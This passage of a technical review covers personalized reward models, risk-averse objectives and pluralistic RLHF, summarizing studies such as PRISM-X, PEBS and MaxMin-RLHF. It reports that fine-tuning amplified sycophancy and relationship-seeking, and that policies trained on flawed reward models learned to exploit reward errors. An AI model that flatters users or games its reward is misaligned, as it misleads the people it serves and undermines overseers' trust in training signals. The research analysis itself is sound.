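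Even the small remaining advantage may not come entirely from personalization, because the two models also had different training objectives. Testing a fifth model that used the personalized weights with another participant's vectors would have shown how much it helps to match the vectors to the right person.

The poor result for prompting is weak evidence about the best current assistants, because the researchers used fairly small open models and did not optimize the prompts. The prompted models also wrote the shortest responses, which explains much of their disadvantage.

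### The traits that fine-tuning amplified

Both fine-tuned models wrote opening responses of about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for prompting. Participants had 57% higher odds of choosing a response if it was 100 characters longer. Adjusting for length reduced the pooled model's advantage more than the personalized model's. After the adjustment, the personalized model still beat the base model on all three measures that Kirk and colleagues checked.

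To measure other changes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 score the models' responses from 1 to 10 on each of four traits. The table compares the two fine-tuned models with the other two. The last column shows how much a participant's rating of a conversation rose with each extra point on a trait, holding length and the other traits constant.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per trait point |
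|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.9 |
| Sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) | +0.50 | 2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting as a friend) | +0.63 | 1.1 |
| Willingness to take a position | −0.11 | No clear effect |

Fine-tuning strengthened traits that people reward, including sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which may not be good for them in the long run. Kirk and colleagues cite research linking sycophancy to less prosocial behavior and relationship-seeking to emotional attachment, but their own trial did not follow participants long enough to observe such effects. The changes are small, and because the analysis groups the two fine-tuned models together, it does not show whether personalization increased sycophancy more than pooled training did.

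Participants also rated how acceptable they found different kinds of personalization on a 100-point scale. Methods that learn from explicit judgments or stated preferences averaged 74, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or physiological responses averaged 53. Preference fine-tuning belongs to the more acceptable group because it learns from ratings that people knowingly give.

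### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographic details, values and written instructions for an AI system. In one version it ranked the four conversations the real participant had held. In the other it held its own conversations with the models and ranked those.

| Source of the ranking | Kendall's τ with the person's ranking | Same favorite |
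|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The simulations were much better at predicting the average. Their estimates of the four models' strengths correlated at 0.98 or higher with those from real participants. But four models are few for a correlation, and the simulation that was given the human conversations ranked pooled fine-tuning first and personalized fine-tuning second, the reverse of the order from real participants.

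GPT-4o was also strongly biased by position. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best 44.9 percent of the time and the model listed last as the best 7.2 percent of the time. Real participants ranked the model in each position as the best between 23 and 29 percent of the time.

The conversations also differed. Simulated users favored general policy debates such as universal basic income, while real people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated users wrote polished, agreeable messages and often repeated details from their profiles. On the 10-point sycophancy scale, simulated users averaged 3.4 and real ones 1.2. A flattering user message tended to precede a more flattering model response in conversations with real people, but a less flattering one in conversations with simulated users.

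These results concern one simple way of simulating people, with a model that is now old, but they still weaken the evidence from studies that use a language model as the rater. Such a study can correctly identify the better of two general-purpose models but be wrong about most individuals' preferences, which are what a personalized model has to predict.

### Adjusting a pooled reward model to each rater

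The original PRISM data allow offline tests, in which researchers hide some of a person's judgments and try to predict them. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) began with a pooled reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on 21,474 pairs from 1,113 people. The model correctly predicted 64.0 percent of the choices of 278 people who were not in the training data.

PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It leaves the reward model unchanged and learns how each person uses the rating scale. The rating s that rater j gives to a response with reward r is

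s = α_j · r + β_j + noise.

The offset β_j is high for people who give generous scores, and the slope α_j is high for people whose scores vary widely between good and bad responses. With only a few ratings, separate estimates for each person are unreliable, so PEBS moves them toward the population average:

adjusted α_j = ω_j · (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω_j) · (population average), where ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j).

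Here τ² is the variance of true slopes across raters, and V_j is the uncertainty of rater j's estimated slope. This τ is unrelated to Kendall's τ. Suppose the average slope is 10, one rater's estimated slope is 20 and τ² is 9. If V_j is 27, the rater's own estimate gets a weight of 0.25 and the adjusted slope is 12.5. With ten times as many similar ratings, V_j falls to 2.7 and the adjusted slope rises to 17.7. The same method adjusts the offset.

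Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants. The table shows the typical error in predicting a hidden rating, measured as root mean squared error on the 100-point scale.

| Adjustment | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.5 |
| Separate estimates for each rater | 23.7 |
| Separate estimates moved toward the average (PEBS) | 23.3 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.6 percent (95 percent interval 7.6 to 9.4 percent) compared with a single adjustment for everyone. It began to help once a rater had given about five ratings, while separate estimates without shrinkage needed about 20. But predictions became worse for 28 percent of raters. Shrinkage is a disadvantage for raters who really are far from the average, especially if they have given few ratings.

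Most of this improvement comes from adjusting for whether a person tends to give high or low scores, not from learning which responses they like. Adjusting only the offset reduced the error by 7.5 percent, while adjusting only the slope reduced it by 0.7 percent. The offset reflects only a person's tendency to score high or low, so it helps even if the rewards are randomly shuffled. It cancels out when the same person compares two responses, and a positive slope cannot change their order, so PEBS left accuracy on pairs unchanged at 68.3 percent in this test.

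The slope can still matter in training because it changes the size of reward gaps relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. But PEBS cannot help a person who prefers the response the pooled model ranks lower. Raj also checked whether six personal characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, could replace individual estimates. Only gender was reliably related to the offset, and it explained less than 2 percent of the variation.

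### Learning a reward model from 20 choices

A separate reward model for each person could learn to rank responses differently, but it needs enough examples from that person. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) tested this approach as a baseline on PRISM. It fine-tuned a small set of extra parameters on about 16 pairs from each person and tested the result on about four other pairs.

They compared it with three methods that don't train a separate reward model. The simplest puts the person's earlier choices in the prompt. Drift combines a list of attributes, such as formality, using different weights for each person. EXACT finds the three attributes that best explain each earlier choice. For a new prompt, it uses the attributes from the most similar earlier prompt, which allows for people who want different styles on different subjects.

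| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices in the prompt | 57.2% | 59.3% | 54.8% |
| Drift | 59.0% | 61.3% | 56.2% |
| Separate reward model | 54.8% | 58.9% | 49.6% |
| EXACT | 66.6% | 65.9% | 66.4% |

The separate reward models scored between chance and nine points above chance. Raj's pooled model scored 64.0 percent on people it had no data about. The test pairs differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that thousands of other people's choices can be more useful than 16 of one's own.

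The figures are also very uncertain. Yu and colleagues ran the test three times with ten people each, on about 120 test pairs in total, so each percentage could easily be off by nine points. They report standard deviations of at most one point between runs, which is surprisingly low for runs of about 40 pairs.

EXACT's lead needs a further check. PRISM often has several pairs for the same prompt, and Yu and colleagues split the pairs at random, so a test prompt could also appear among the earlier choices. This overlap would especially help a method that searches for similar prompts.

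### When raters supply thousands of choices

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods with far more data, but only one of their three datasets, TL;DR, contains judgments from people. From it, they selected the five workers who had labeled the most summaries. The raters in PersonalLLM are eight existing reward models, and P-SOUPS simulates raters with opposite preferences about expertise, level of detail and style.

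The datasets differ greatly in how much raters disagree. At least one rater dissents on every pair in P-SOUPS, on 87 percent of pairs in PersonalLLM and on 49 percent in TL;DR. Each TL;DR worker agrees with the majority vote on 81 to 87 percent of pairs, which leaves little room for personalization.

The table shows average accuracy with the largest training sets, which contained 35,000 to 100,000 samples.

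| Method | P-SOUPS (simulated) | PersonalLLM (simulated) | TL;DR (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no new training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Similar earlier choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| One pooled reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Pooled model with the rater's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Group preference optimization (GPO) | 51% | 81% | 59% |
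| Separate reward model for each rater | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Shared reward model with learned rater vectors | 86% | 88% | 68% |

GPO is a form of in-context adaptation. The method in the last row is the reward-model counterpart of P-DPO, the personalized method in the PRISM-X trial.

Learned rater vectors beat a simple rater ID by 36 points on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, where the raters were real workers, they beat a pooled model by only four points and a reward model with no new training by three. Even this small gain required a lot of data. With 1,000 training samples, the pooled model scored 59 percent on TL;DR, ahead of learned vectors at 57 percent and separate models at 56 percent.

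The TL;DR workers followed a strict rubric, which may hide some of the value of personalization. But the benefit was also small in PRISM-X, where participants were free to apply their own standards.

### Raters in the minority

An average can hide large benefits for a few people. In PersonalLLM, one of the eight simulated raters agrees with the majority vote on only 33 percent of pairs. The table shows how accurately four methods predicted this rater's choices, and each method's lowest accuracy among the other seven raters.

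| Method | Minority rater | Lowest among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 35% | 58% |
| Learned rater vectors | 57% | 83% |
| Separate reward models | 71% | 73% |
| GPO | 81% | 46% |

The pooled model predicted the minority rater's choices far less accurately than chance. Learned vectors had the best average accuracy but were less accurate for this rater than a separate model, probably because the vectors share a reward model that the majority's choices dominate. GPO was the most accurate for the minority rater but did worse than chance for two other raters. VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's for all eight raters, which would happen if its latent codes had collapsed.

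The result shows why researchers should report accuracy for each rater. The minority rater is itself a reward model, so the result doesn't show how many real people are in this position. None of the five TL;DR workers disagreed with the majority nearly as often as that simulated rater did.

### Effects on safety scores

Dong and colleagues also measured the loss of general abilities during adaptation, which they call a personalization tax. They started from a reward model that was already good at safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench. The table shows how often the model preferred the safer response.

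| Reward model | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Separate models for each rater | 82% | 88% | 93% |
| Pooled model | 70% | 83% | 87% |

Separate models trained on P-SOUPS lost ten points of safety accuracy, while a single pooled model trained on the same data lost 22. Reasoning accuracy fell from 84 to 77 percent with separate models and to 58 percent with the pooled one. The loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on this data, and personalization reduced it. Contradictory labels may have done more damage when one model had to fit all of them.

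On TL;DR, the only dataset with human raters, separate models lost no safety accuracy. The tests cover only the reward models, so they don't show whether a policy trained with them would give more harmful responses.

### Benchmark accuracy and better responses

Accuracy on pairs is useful only if a more accurate reward model leads to better responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this connection with 2,830 questions that people asked online, each with a rubric listing what that person wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that follows the rubric and one that avoids it. Human annotators rated both as generally good but scored the second slightly lower on quality.

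The best reward model reached 75.9 percent accuracy in one of the three subject areas. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 97.8 and 99.1 percent when it was given the rubric. But the main test gives the reward models no information about the user, so it mostly measures how well they predict what anyone asking the question would want. Adding the user's raw history lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when another model converted the history into a predicted rubric.

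The benchmark also differs from a test of personal choice, because the users never compared the two responses. Some of the difference between the two responses may be stylistic, since a classifier given only the frequencies of common function words identified the preferred one 61 to 65 percent of the time.

Ma and colleagues tested the connection with better responses by using six general reward models to guide a small language model. In one test, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses. In the other, the researchers used proximal policy optimization to train the language model on the rewards. Another language model then judged the responses against the users' rubrics.

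The benchmark's ranking of the reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the results of the first test and 0.37 with those of the second. Two earlier personalized benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts downstream performance well, but with six models a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The benchmark identified the best of the six, but the model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both downstream tests.

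Raj cites similar results by Rezk and colleagues. On another personalized benchmark, they found rank correlations of only 0.08 to 0.31 between the accuracy of reward models and the accuracy of the resulting policies. A gain of a few points in predicting choices is therefore weak evidence that users will get better answers.

### Personalization in deployed assistants

Hundreds of millions of people already use assistants with some form of personalization. According to Kirk and colleagues, these systems mainly personalize by adding information to the prompt, such as the user's written instructions or a summary of earlier conversations. This doesn't require a reward model for each user, and the assistant's parameters stay the same for everyone.

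The methods Kirk and colleagues discuss for learning a user's preferences from comparisons come from research papers, and researchers have tested most of them on simulated users. So the popularity of personalized assistants is evidence that people value personalization, but not that personalized reward models work in everyday use.

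## Risk-averse policy optimization

A developer who trains a single policy for everyone has to decide what it should do when raters disagree. One option is a risk-averse objective, which trains the policy to avoid responses that some raters strongly dislike, even if the average rater likes them. This requires a reward distribution for each response, because a single score has no lower tail.

### Scoring the lower tail

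Suppose the rewards for response A have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and those for response B have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2. B is better on average, but A ranks higher on three common risk-averse scores.

The simplest subtracts a multiple k of the standard deviation from the mean:

μ − kσ.

Another is a lower quantile Q_q, the value that the reward falls below with probability q. For a normal distribution,

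Q_q = μ + Φ⁻¹(q) · σ,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ in the probit loss. Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645, so the 5% quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean.

The third score is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward in the worst share α of cases. For a continuous distribution,

CVaR_α = E[r | r ≤ Q_α].

| Score | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.50 |
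| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 5% quantile | 0.18 | −1.79 |
| Average of the worst 5% | −0.03 | −2.63 |

With normal distributions, all three scores have the form μ − kσ, where k is 1.645 for the 5% quantile and 2.06 for the average of the worst 5%. A scores higher whenever k is above one third, which corresponds to any quantile below about 37%.

With other distributions the scores can differ sharply, because a quantile doesn't depend on how low the rewards below it are. If 4% of raters give a response −100 and the rest give it 1, its 5% quantile is 1, but the average of its worst 5% is about −80.

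Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train with an equivalent formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α = max over η of { η − E[max(η − r, 0)] / α }.

The best value for the threshold η is the α quantile. Each reward below η lowers the score by its shortfall divided by α. Gradient training can adjust η and the policy together. The policy also takes α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it is without retraining.

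However, these methods define the tail over responses, not raters. The policy samples many responses to a prompt, one reward model scores them, and training raises the lowest scores. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses CVaR in the same way. This makes bad responses even rarer, but a response that half of raters love and half hate may get a middling score and never enter the tail. To protect the dissatisfied half, the tail must consist of different raters' rewards for the same response.

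### Penalty strength and the KL term

A fourth score comes from the same mathematics as the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who can make the reward distribution worse but pays a price for moving it away from the model's estimate. If the price is τ times the KL divergence between the two distributions, the response's worst-case value is

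−τ log E[e^(−r/τ)].

This is the entropic value. It approaches the mean when τ is large and the lowest possible reward when τ is small. For a normal distribution it equals μ − σ²/(2τ). Hahami and colleagues use the same τ for the adversary and for the policy's drift penalty, which leaves one less setting to tune. They note that the two could differ. They use the formula for a reward model's uncertainty, but it applies equally to a distribution of raters' rewards.

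Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of a mean-and-variance model, and how much this matters depends on the risk-averse score. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by three triples every quantile, so ranking responses by a quantile gives the same order. A developer who only wants to pick the response with the highest 5% quantile can therefore ignore the scale.

Policy training is more sensitive to the scale of the scores, because the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/τ). If A and B start out equally likely and τ is 1, their 5% quantiles make A about 7 times as likely as B. Tripling the scores makes A about 370 times as likely, because the same drift penalty is much weaker relative to the reward.

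With the entropic value, even the ranking can change, because tripling the standard deviation multiplies the variance by nine. At τ = 10, B scores 1.30 and A scores 0.99. After tripling, A scores 2.89 and B scores 2.70. Tripling τ as well would undo both effects, but a developer can't determine the right scale from comparisons.

### The harmful-response case study

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested risk aversion on reward models trained on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some response pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They collected pairs of one safe and one harmful response to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with human raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

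| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
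| Categorical, scored by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Switching the categorical model from its mean to its 1% quantile cut the rate from 32.1 to 13.4 percent and left helpfulness accuracy unchanged. Without risk aversion, however, both distributional models did worse than the standard model trained on the same labels. The risk-averse categorical model therefore improved on the standard model by a smaller margin, about 12 points, and its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower.

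The quantile works because a harmful answer can look good by one standard and terrible by the other, which gives it a wide distribution. Developers don't need to know which standard each label reflects. The harmlessness-only model had a far lower rate, but its helpfulness accuracy was no better than chance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues scored fixed pairs of responses and did not train a policy. Training optimizes a policy to produce high-scoring responses, which could include harmful ones to which the reward model wrongly assigns a narrow distribution.

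### Quantile regression reward models

In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained policies with a reward model that predicts 19 quantiles, from 5 to 95 percent, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and safety. For the 5% quantile, the training loss penalizes predicting one point too high 19 times as heavily as predicting one point too low, so the best prediction is a value that only 5 percent of the scores fall below. A separate network uses the prompt to weight the attributes. The reward model scored 91.2 percent on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ARMO, a similar model without distributions.

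Dorka then trained two policies based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on HH-RLHF prompts. One maximized the mean reward. The other maximized

E[−e^(−λr)],

which ranks responses in the same order as the entropic value with τ = 1/λ. By the end of training, the risk-averse policy's responses had higher quantiles from 5 to 25 percent and a similar mean.

The test shows that a policy can learn a risk-averse objective without losing average reward. It is weaker evidence about real raters, because the same reward model trained and evaluated both policies. The spread of the model's reward distribution does not directly measure rater disagreement. Dorka did not train on raters' conflicting labels for the same response and leaves that to future work.

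The model can hide conflict between attributes because it averages their quantiles. Suppose a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the two attributes have equal weights. Every combined quantile is then 0.5, so the response appears to have no spread. The risk-averse models in the HH-RLHF case study needed to detect this kind of conflict.

### Penalizing overlap

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, argue that a standard deviation is a poor measure of uncertainty because its size matters only relative to the differences between means. They instead penalize each response by the average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between its reward distribution and those of other recent responses. Tripling all the means and standard deviations doesn't change this penalty.

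In their experiments, a policy trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model reached its best win rate after about 600 steps and then got worse. The penalized policy kept improving for longer and reached a higher peak. The researchers also reversed some of the training labels. The measured uncertainty was greatest when they reversed about half, so the measure responds to contradictory labels.

Overlap does not reliably measure disagreement, though. If a typical response has a standard deviation of 1, another response with the same mean and standard deviation overlaps with it completely. A divisive response with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 has an overlap of 0.77, so it gets a smaller penalty. If both responses instead have means four points above the typical one, the overlaps are 0.14 and 0.52, and the divisive response gets the larger penalty. The method is better suited to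 its stated purpose of stopping policies from exploiting errors in the reward model.

### Policies guided by anchored rewards

Fang and colleagues tested their anchored mean-and-variance models, which learn a reward scale from coarse quality labels, in two ways. The first was best-of-n selection, in which a language model generates n responses and a reward model picks one. In the second, they used the reward models to train the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They trained the reward models on MultiPref and used a language model with 1 billion parameters. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the responses on 500 prompts.

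The anchored models chose better responses than the unanchored ones. Choosing by a lower quantile also raised the average UltraRM score. If the spread reflected only differences in taste, avoiding responses with a wide spread should have lowered average quality or left it unchanged. The improvement suggests that a wide spread is partly a sign that the model has overestimated a response's mean reward.

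In PPO training, policies guided by anchored models stayed stable. Those guided by the unanchored mean-and-variance model or by a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes soon deteriorated because they learned to exploit errors in the reward. This supports anchors more than risk aversion, since Fang and colleagues report the quantile comparison only for best-of-n selection. UltraRM also gives each response a single score, so neither test shows whether fewer people would dislike the results.

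### Selection with ratings from several people

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it uses human ratings. It chooses among a fixed set of candidate responses without retraining the policy. One version picks the response with the highest entropic value. Another picks the response with the smallest spread among those whose entropic value is close to the best. *DARC* uses one group of raters to select responses and another to evaluate them.

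| Prompts | Selection rule | Mean rating | Spread across raters | Average for the worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Highest mean | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| All | Highest entropic value | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| All | Smallest spread among the near-best | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| Most contested fifth | Highest mean | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Most contested fifth | Highest entropic value | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
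| Most contested fifth | Smallest spread among the near-best | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

The smallest-spread rule made little difference where raters agreed. In the least contested fifth of prompts, it tied with the highest-mean rule 80 times out of 100 and raised the average rating by 0.13. In the most contested fifth, it won 51 times, lost 4 times and raised the average by 1.04.

Risk aversion improved the mean rating as well as the spread. Every rule selected from the same candidates, so the highest-mean rule would have had the best mean rating if it had used each response's true average. Part of the benefit must therefore come from correcting errors in the estimated averages.

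Zou and colleagues explain why a penalty on spread can help. The average of n ratings has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. If σ is 2, the average is off by about one point with four raters but only by 0.1 with 400. Picking the response with the highest average from a small sample therefore favors divisive responses that got high ratings by chance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* similarly proposes choosing the response whose estimated reward has the highest lower confidence bound.

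A developer who uses the penalty to correct estimation errors should reduce it as ratings accumulate, but one who uses it to protect dissatisfied raters should keep it, because collecting more ratings doesn't reduce their dissatisfaction.

Few real prompts come with ratings from several people, so Zou and colleagues also tested a substitute. They rewrote a response several times in the same style and measured how much a reward model's score changed. The score change had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after they controlled for mean reward and length. It is useful for choosing which prompts people should check, but it measures the reward model's sensitivity to wording, which can differ from human disagreement.

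### Risk aversion in the college-aid example

Risk aversion can also work against a minority. In the college-aid example, suppose that mentioning the Pell Grant has a reward of 10 for the 20 percent of students with low incomes and −1 for everyone else, while leaving it out has a reward of 0 for everyone. Mentioning the grant has a mean reward of 1.2, so a policy that maximizes mean reward would mention it.

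Its 5% quantile is −1, and so is the average of its worst 5 percent, because 80 percent of students lose a point. Both scores favor leaving the grant out. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (4.4) makes the grant look much worse, with a 5% quantile of −6.0, although no student loses more than one point. The normal distribution is symmetric, so large gains for some students also stretch its lower tail. Hahami and colleagues describe a similar problem with a two-peaked distribution, where the normal approximation can fall below the lowest actual score.

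The normal approximation also penalizes the grant for being more useful. If the grant were worth 100 points to low-income students, the mean would rise to 19.2, but the estimated 5% quantile would fall to −47, while the true quantile would stay at −1. With either quantile, a risk-averse rule rejects information that the minority needs.

This result depends on where each student's reward scale starts. Suppose low-income students have a reward of −10 for missing the grant and 0 for hearing about it.

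| Starting point | Response | Low-income students (20%) | Other students (80%) | True 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the grant out is 0 for everyone | Mention the grant | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Leaving the grant out is 0 for everyone | Leave it out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing the grant is a loss | Mention the grant | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Missing the grant is a loss | Leave it out | −10 | 0 | −10 |

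In both versions, each student has the same preference, equally strong, and mentioning the grant is better by 1.2 points on average. But the 5% quantile is higher for leaving the grant out in one version and for mentioning it in the other. Comparisons measure only differences between a person's rewards, so they can't be used to tell which starting point is right. Max–min training, which protects the worst-off group, has the same problem. Ratings of single responses on a scale with clear labels, such as "harmful" or "acceptable", would help if raters used the labels the same way.

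### Danger and taste

A low reward from a minority of raters can indicate a problem with a response. One rater may notice a factual error that the others missed, or see that the answer could injure someone, possibly a person outside the conversation. The other raters' approval then does not justify giving the response. Risk aversion suits these cases, and the HH-RLHF case study was designed to consist of them.

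Disagreements about style, the most common kind in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, are different because a rater who dislikes a long answer usually just wants a shorter one. In the earlier example with three tastes in summaries, the short and long summaries have a higher mean than the medium one, but a standard deviation of 1.9 rather than 0. The rule μ − kσ therefore picks the medium summary for any k above 0.18, although two thirds of raters would strongly prefer something else. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes a related objection to methods that allow for diverse preferences but still reduce several acceptable responses to one.

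The spread of ratings alone doesn't show whether raters disagree about danger or taste. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives rewards less weight in training where annotations vary, which could discourage an unusual style as well as a dangerous answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls for more research into the sources of disagreement, which a risk-averse developer needs to know. The developer could use a lower quantile for ratings of harm and accuracy, and the mean for ratings of style.

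Even for safety, a very low quantile gives a few raters a lot of power. With a 1% quantile, 2% of raters can block a response by rating it as terrible, whether they are right, careless or trying to manipulate the result. CVaR has a similar weakness. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) points out that CVaR multiplies the weight of the worst cases by up to 1/α, or 20 for the worst 5%, so corrupted comparisons can change which cases form the tail.

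Current datasets also have too few raters per response to measure the far tail of the ratings directly. With three to five ratings, an estimate of the lowest 1 percent depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution and on what the model has learned about similar responses.

Refusals are difficult for risk-averse optimization even when the subject is clearly safety. Some raters object to complying and others object to refusing, so both responses can have reward distributions with a bad lower tail. A risk-averse policy may then learn to give a vague, partial answer that nobody strongly dislikes, whether or not it is safe or useful.

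## Training policies that serve raters who disagree

A risk-averse policy gives every user the same behavior and avoids responses that some raters strongly dislike. Developers may have other aims. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer an answer that supports banning cars from a city center and 40 percent prefer one that opposes the ban. A single policy for everyone might support the ban, oppose it or stay neutral. A steerable policy fits its answer to each user. A distributional policy supports the ban in about 60 percent of its answers. Under Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable, the answer presents both views. The terms steerable, distributional and Overton pluralism come from Sorensen and colleagues. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) extends their framework to values that change over time.

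| Aim | What users get | What the reward model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | The same behavior for all users | Each type's rewards or a reward distribution, plus a rule for combining them |
| Steerable policy | Answers that fit the user | A personalized reward model, or several reward functions and a way to choose among them |
| Distributional policy | Answers that vary as much as opinion does | Several reward functions whose weights match the vote shares |
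| Overton pluralism | Several views, in one answer or side by side | Several complete reward functions, so that each view is coherent |

A separate reward distribution for each response is enough to train a single policy on a lower quantile. It doesn't serve the other aims well, because it doesn't show how a rater's opinions of different responses are related. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model achieves the distributional aim only in special cases, because a policy with a small drift penalty overrepresents the majority's preferences. Steering is worthwhile only if users' tastes differ enough, and in the PRISM-X trial personalized fine-tuning beat pooled fine-tuning 51 percent of the time.

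### Average reward or the worst-off type

A developer who wants one policy has to combine the rewards of different rater types. If type k has reward function r_k and weight w_k, maximizing average reward means choosing the policy π with the highest value of

E[Σ_k w_k r_k(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Max–min training instead maximizes the average reward of whichever type does worst:

min_k E[r_k(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

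Suppose 80 percent of raters want detailed answers and 20 percent want brief ones.

| Response | Reward for the 80% | Reward for the 20% | Average reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Brief | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the drift penalty is negligible, maximizing the average produces only detailed answers, and max–min training produces only medium ones. But if both types gave the medium answer a reward of 1, the max–min policy would choose at random between detailed and brief answers. Each type would get 2 on average, although every answer would give one type 0. The max–min objective also averages over prompts, so a policy can give a type low rewards on one subject and make up for them with high rewards on another.

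Max–min training ignores the size of each type, but by the minimax theorem, the max–min policy also maximizes some weighted average of the types' rewards. In the table, weights of one half each lead to the same medium answer. In max–min training the weights depend on the rewards, while a developer who maximizes an average sets them in advance.

### MaxMin-RLHF

An early version of this approach for language models came from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first proved that a single reward model must misrepresent some groups. For rewards that are linear in a response's features, the distance between the pooled model's parameters and those of group u is at least

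ε(1 − w_u) / (4D),

where w_u is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the features. For the same ε, the bound is four times as high for a group of 20 percent as for a group of 80 percent.

The method has two stages. The first uses a version of expectation–maximization that alternates between assigning each rater entirely to the type whose reward model best explains that rater's choices and refitting each type's reward model. The second trains the policy by repeatedly finding the type with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updating the policy to increase that type's reward, using proximal policy optimization.

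In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of simulated raters preferred positive movie reviews and 20 percent preferred short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the max–min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case, because one review can satisfy both groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the differing preferences of three pairs of rater groups, all simulated by GPT-4. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67 percent of the first group's choices and 70 percent of the second's. With ten times as many raters in the first group, the reward model predicted 72 percent of that group's choices and 42 percent of the second's. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained policies to the original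 model, averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Max–min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, ten times as many raters in group A | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Group B did 12 points better with max–min training than with the single reward trained on unequal groups. But the max–min reward models apparently learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fairer comparison is with the middle row, where the advantage is about four points. Each test used only 50 prompts, so a difference of about four points is very uncertain. The experiment also had no policy trained on the average of the two learned rewards, so the gain could come from learning the rewards separately rather than from the max–min rule.

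*MPO* (2025) compares max–min training with maximizing a weighted sum of rewards and argues that both have practical limitations. It proposes mixing preferences in a post-processing step. The exact solution for the best policy shows why mixing is possible. If π_k is the best policy for type k and the weights sum to one, the best policy for the weighted average of the rewards is proportional to

Π_k π_k(y | x)^(w_k).

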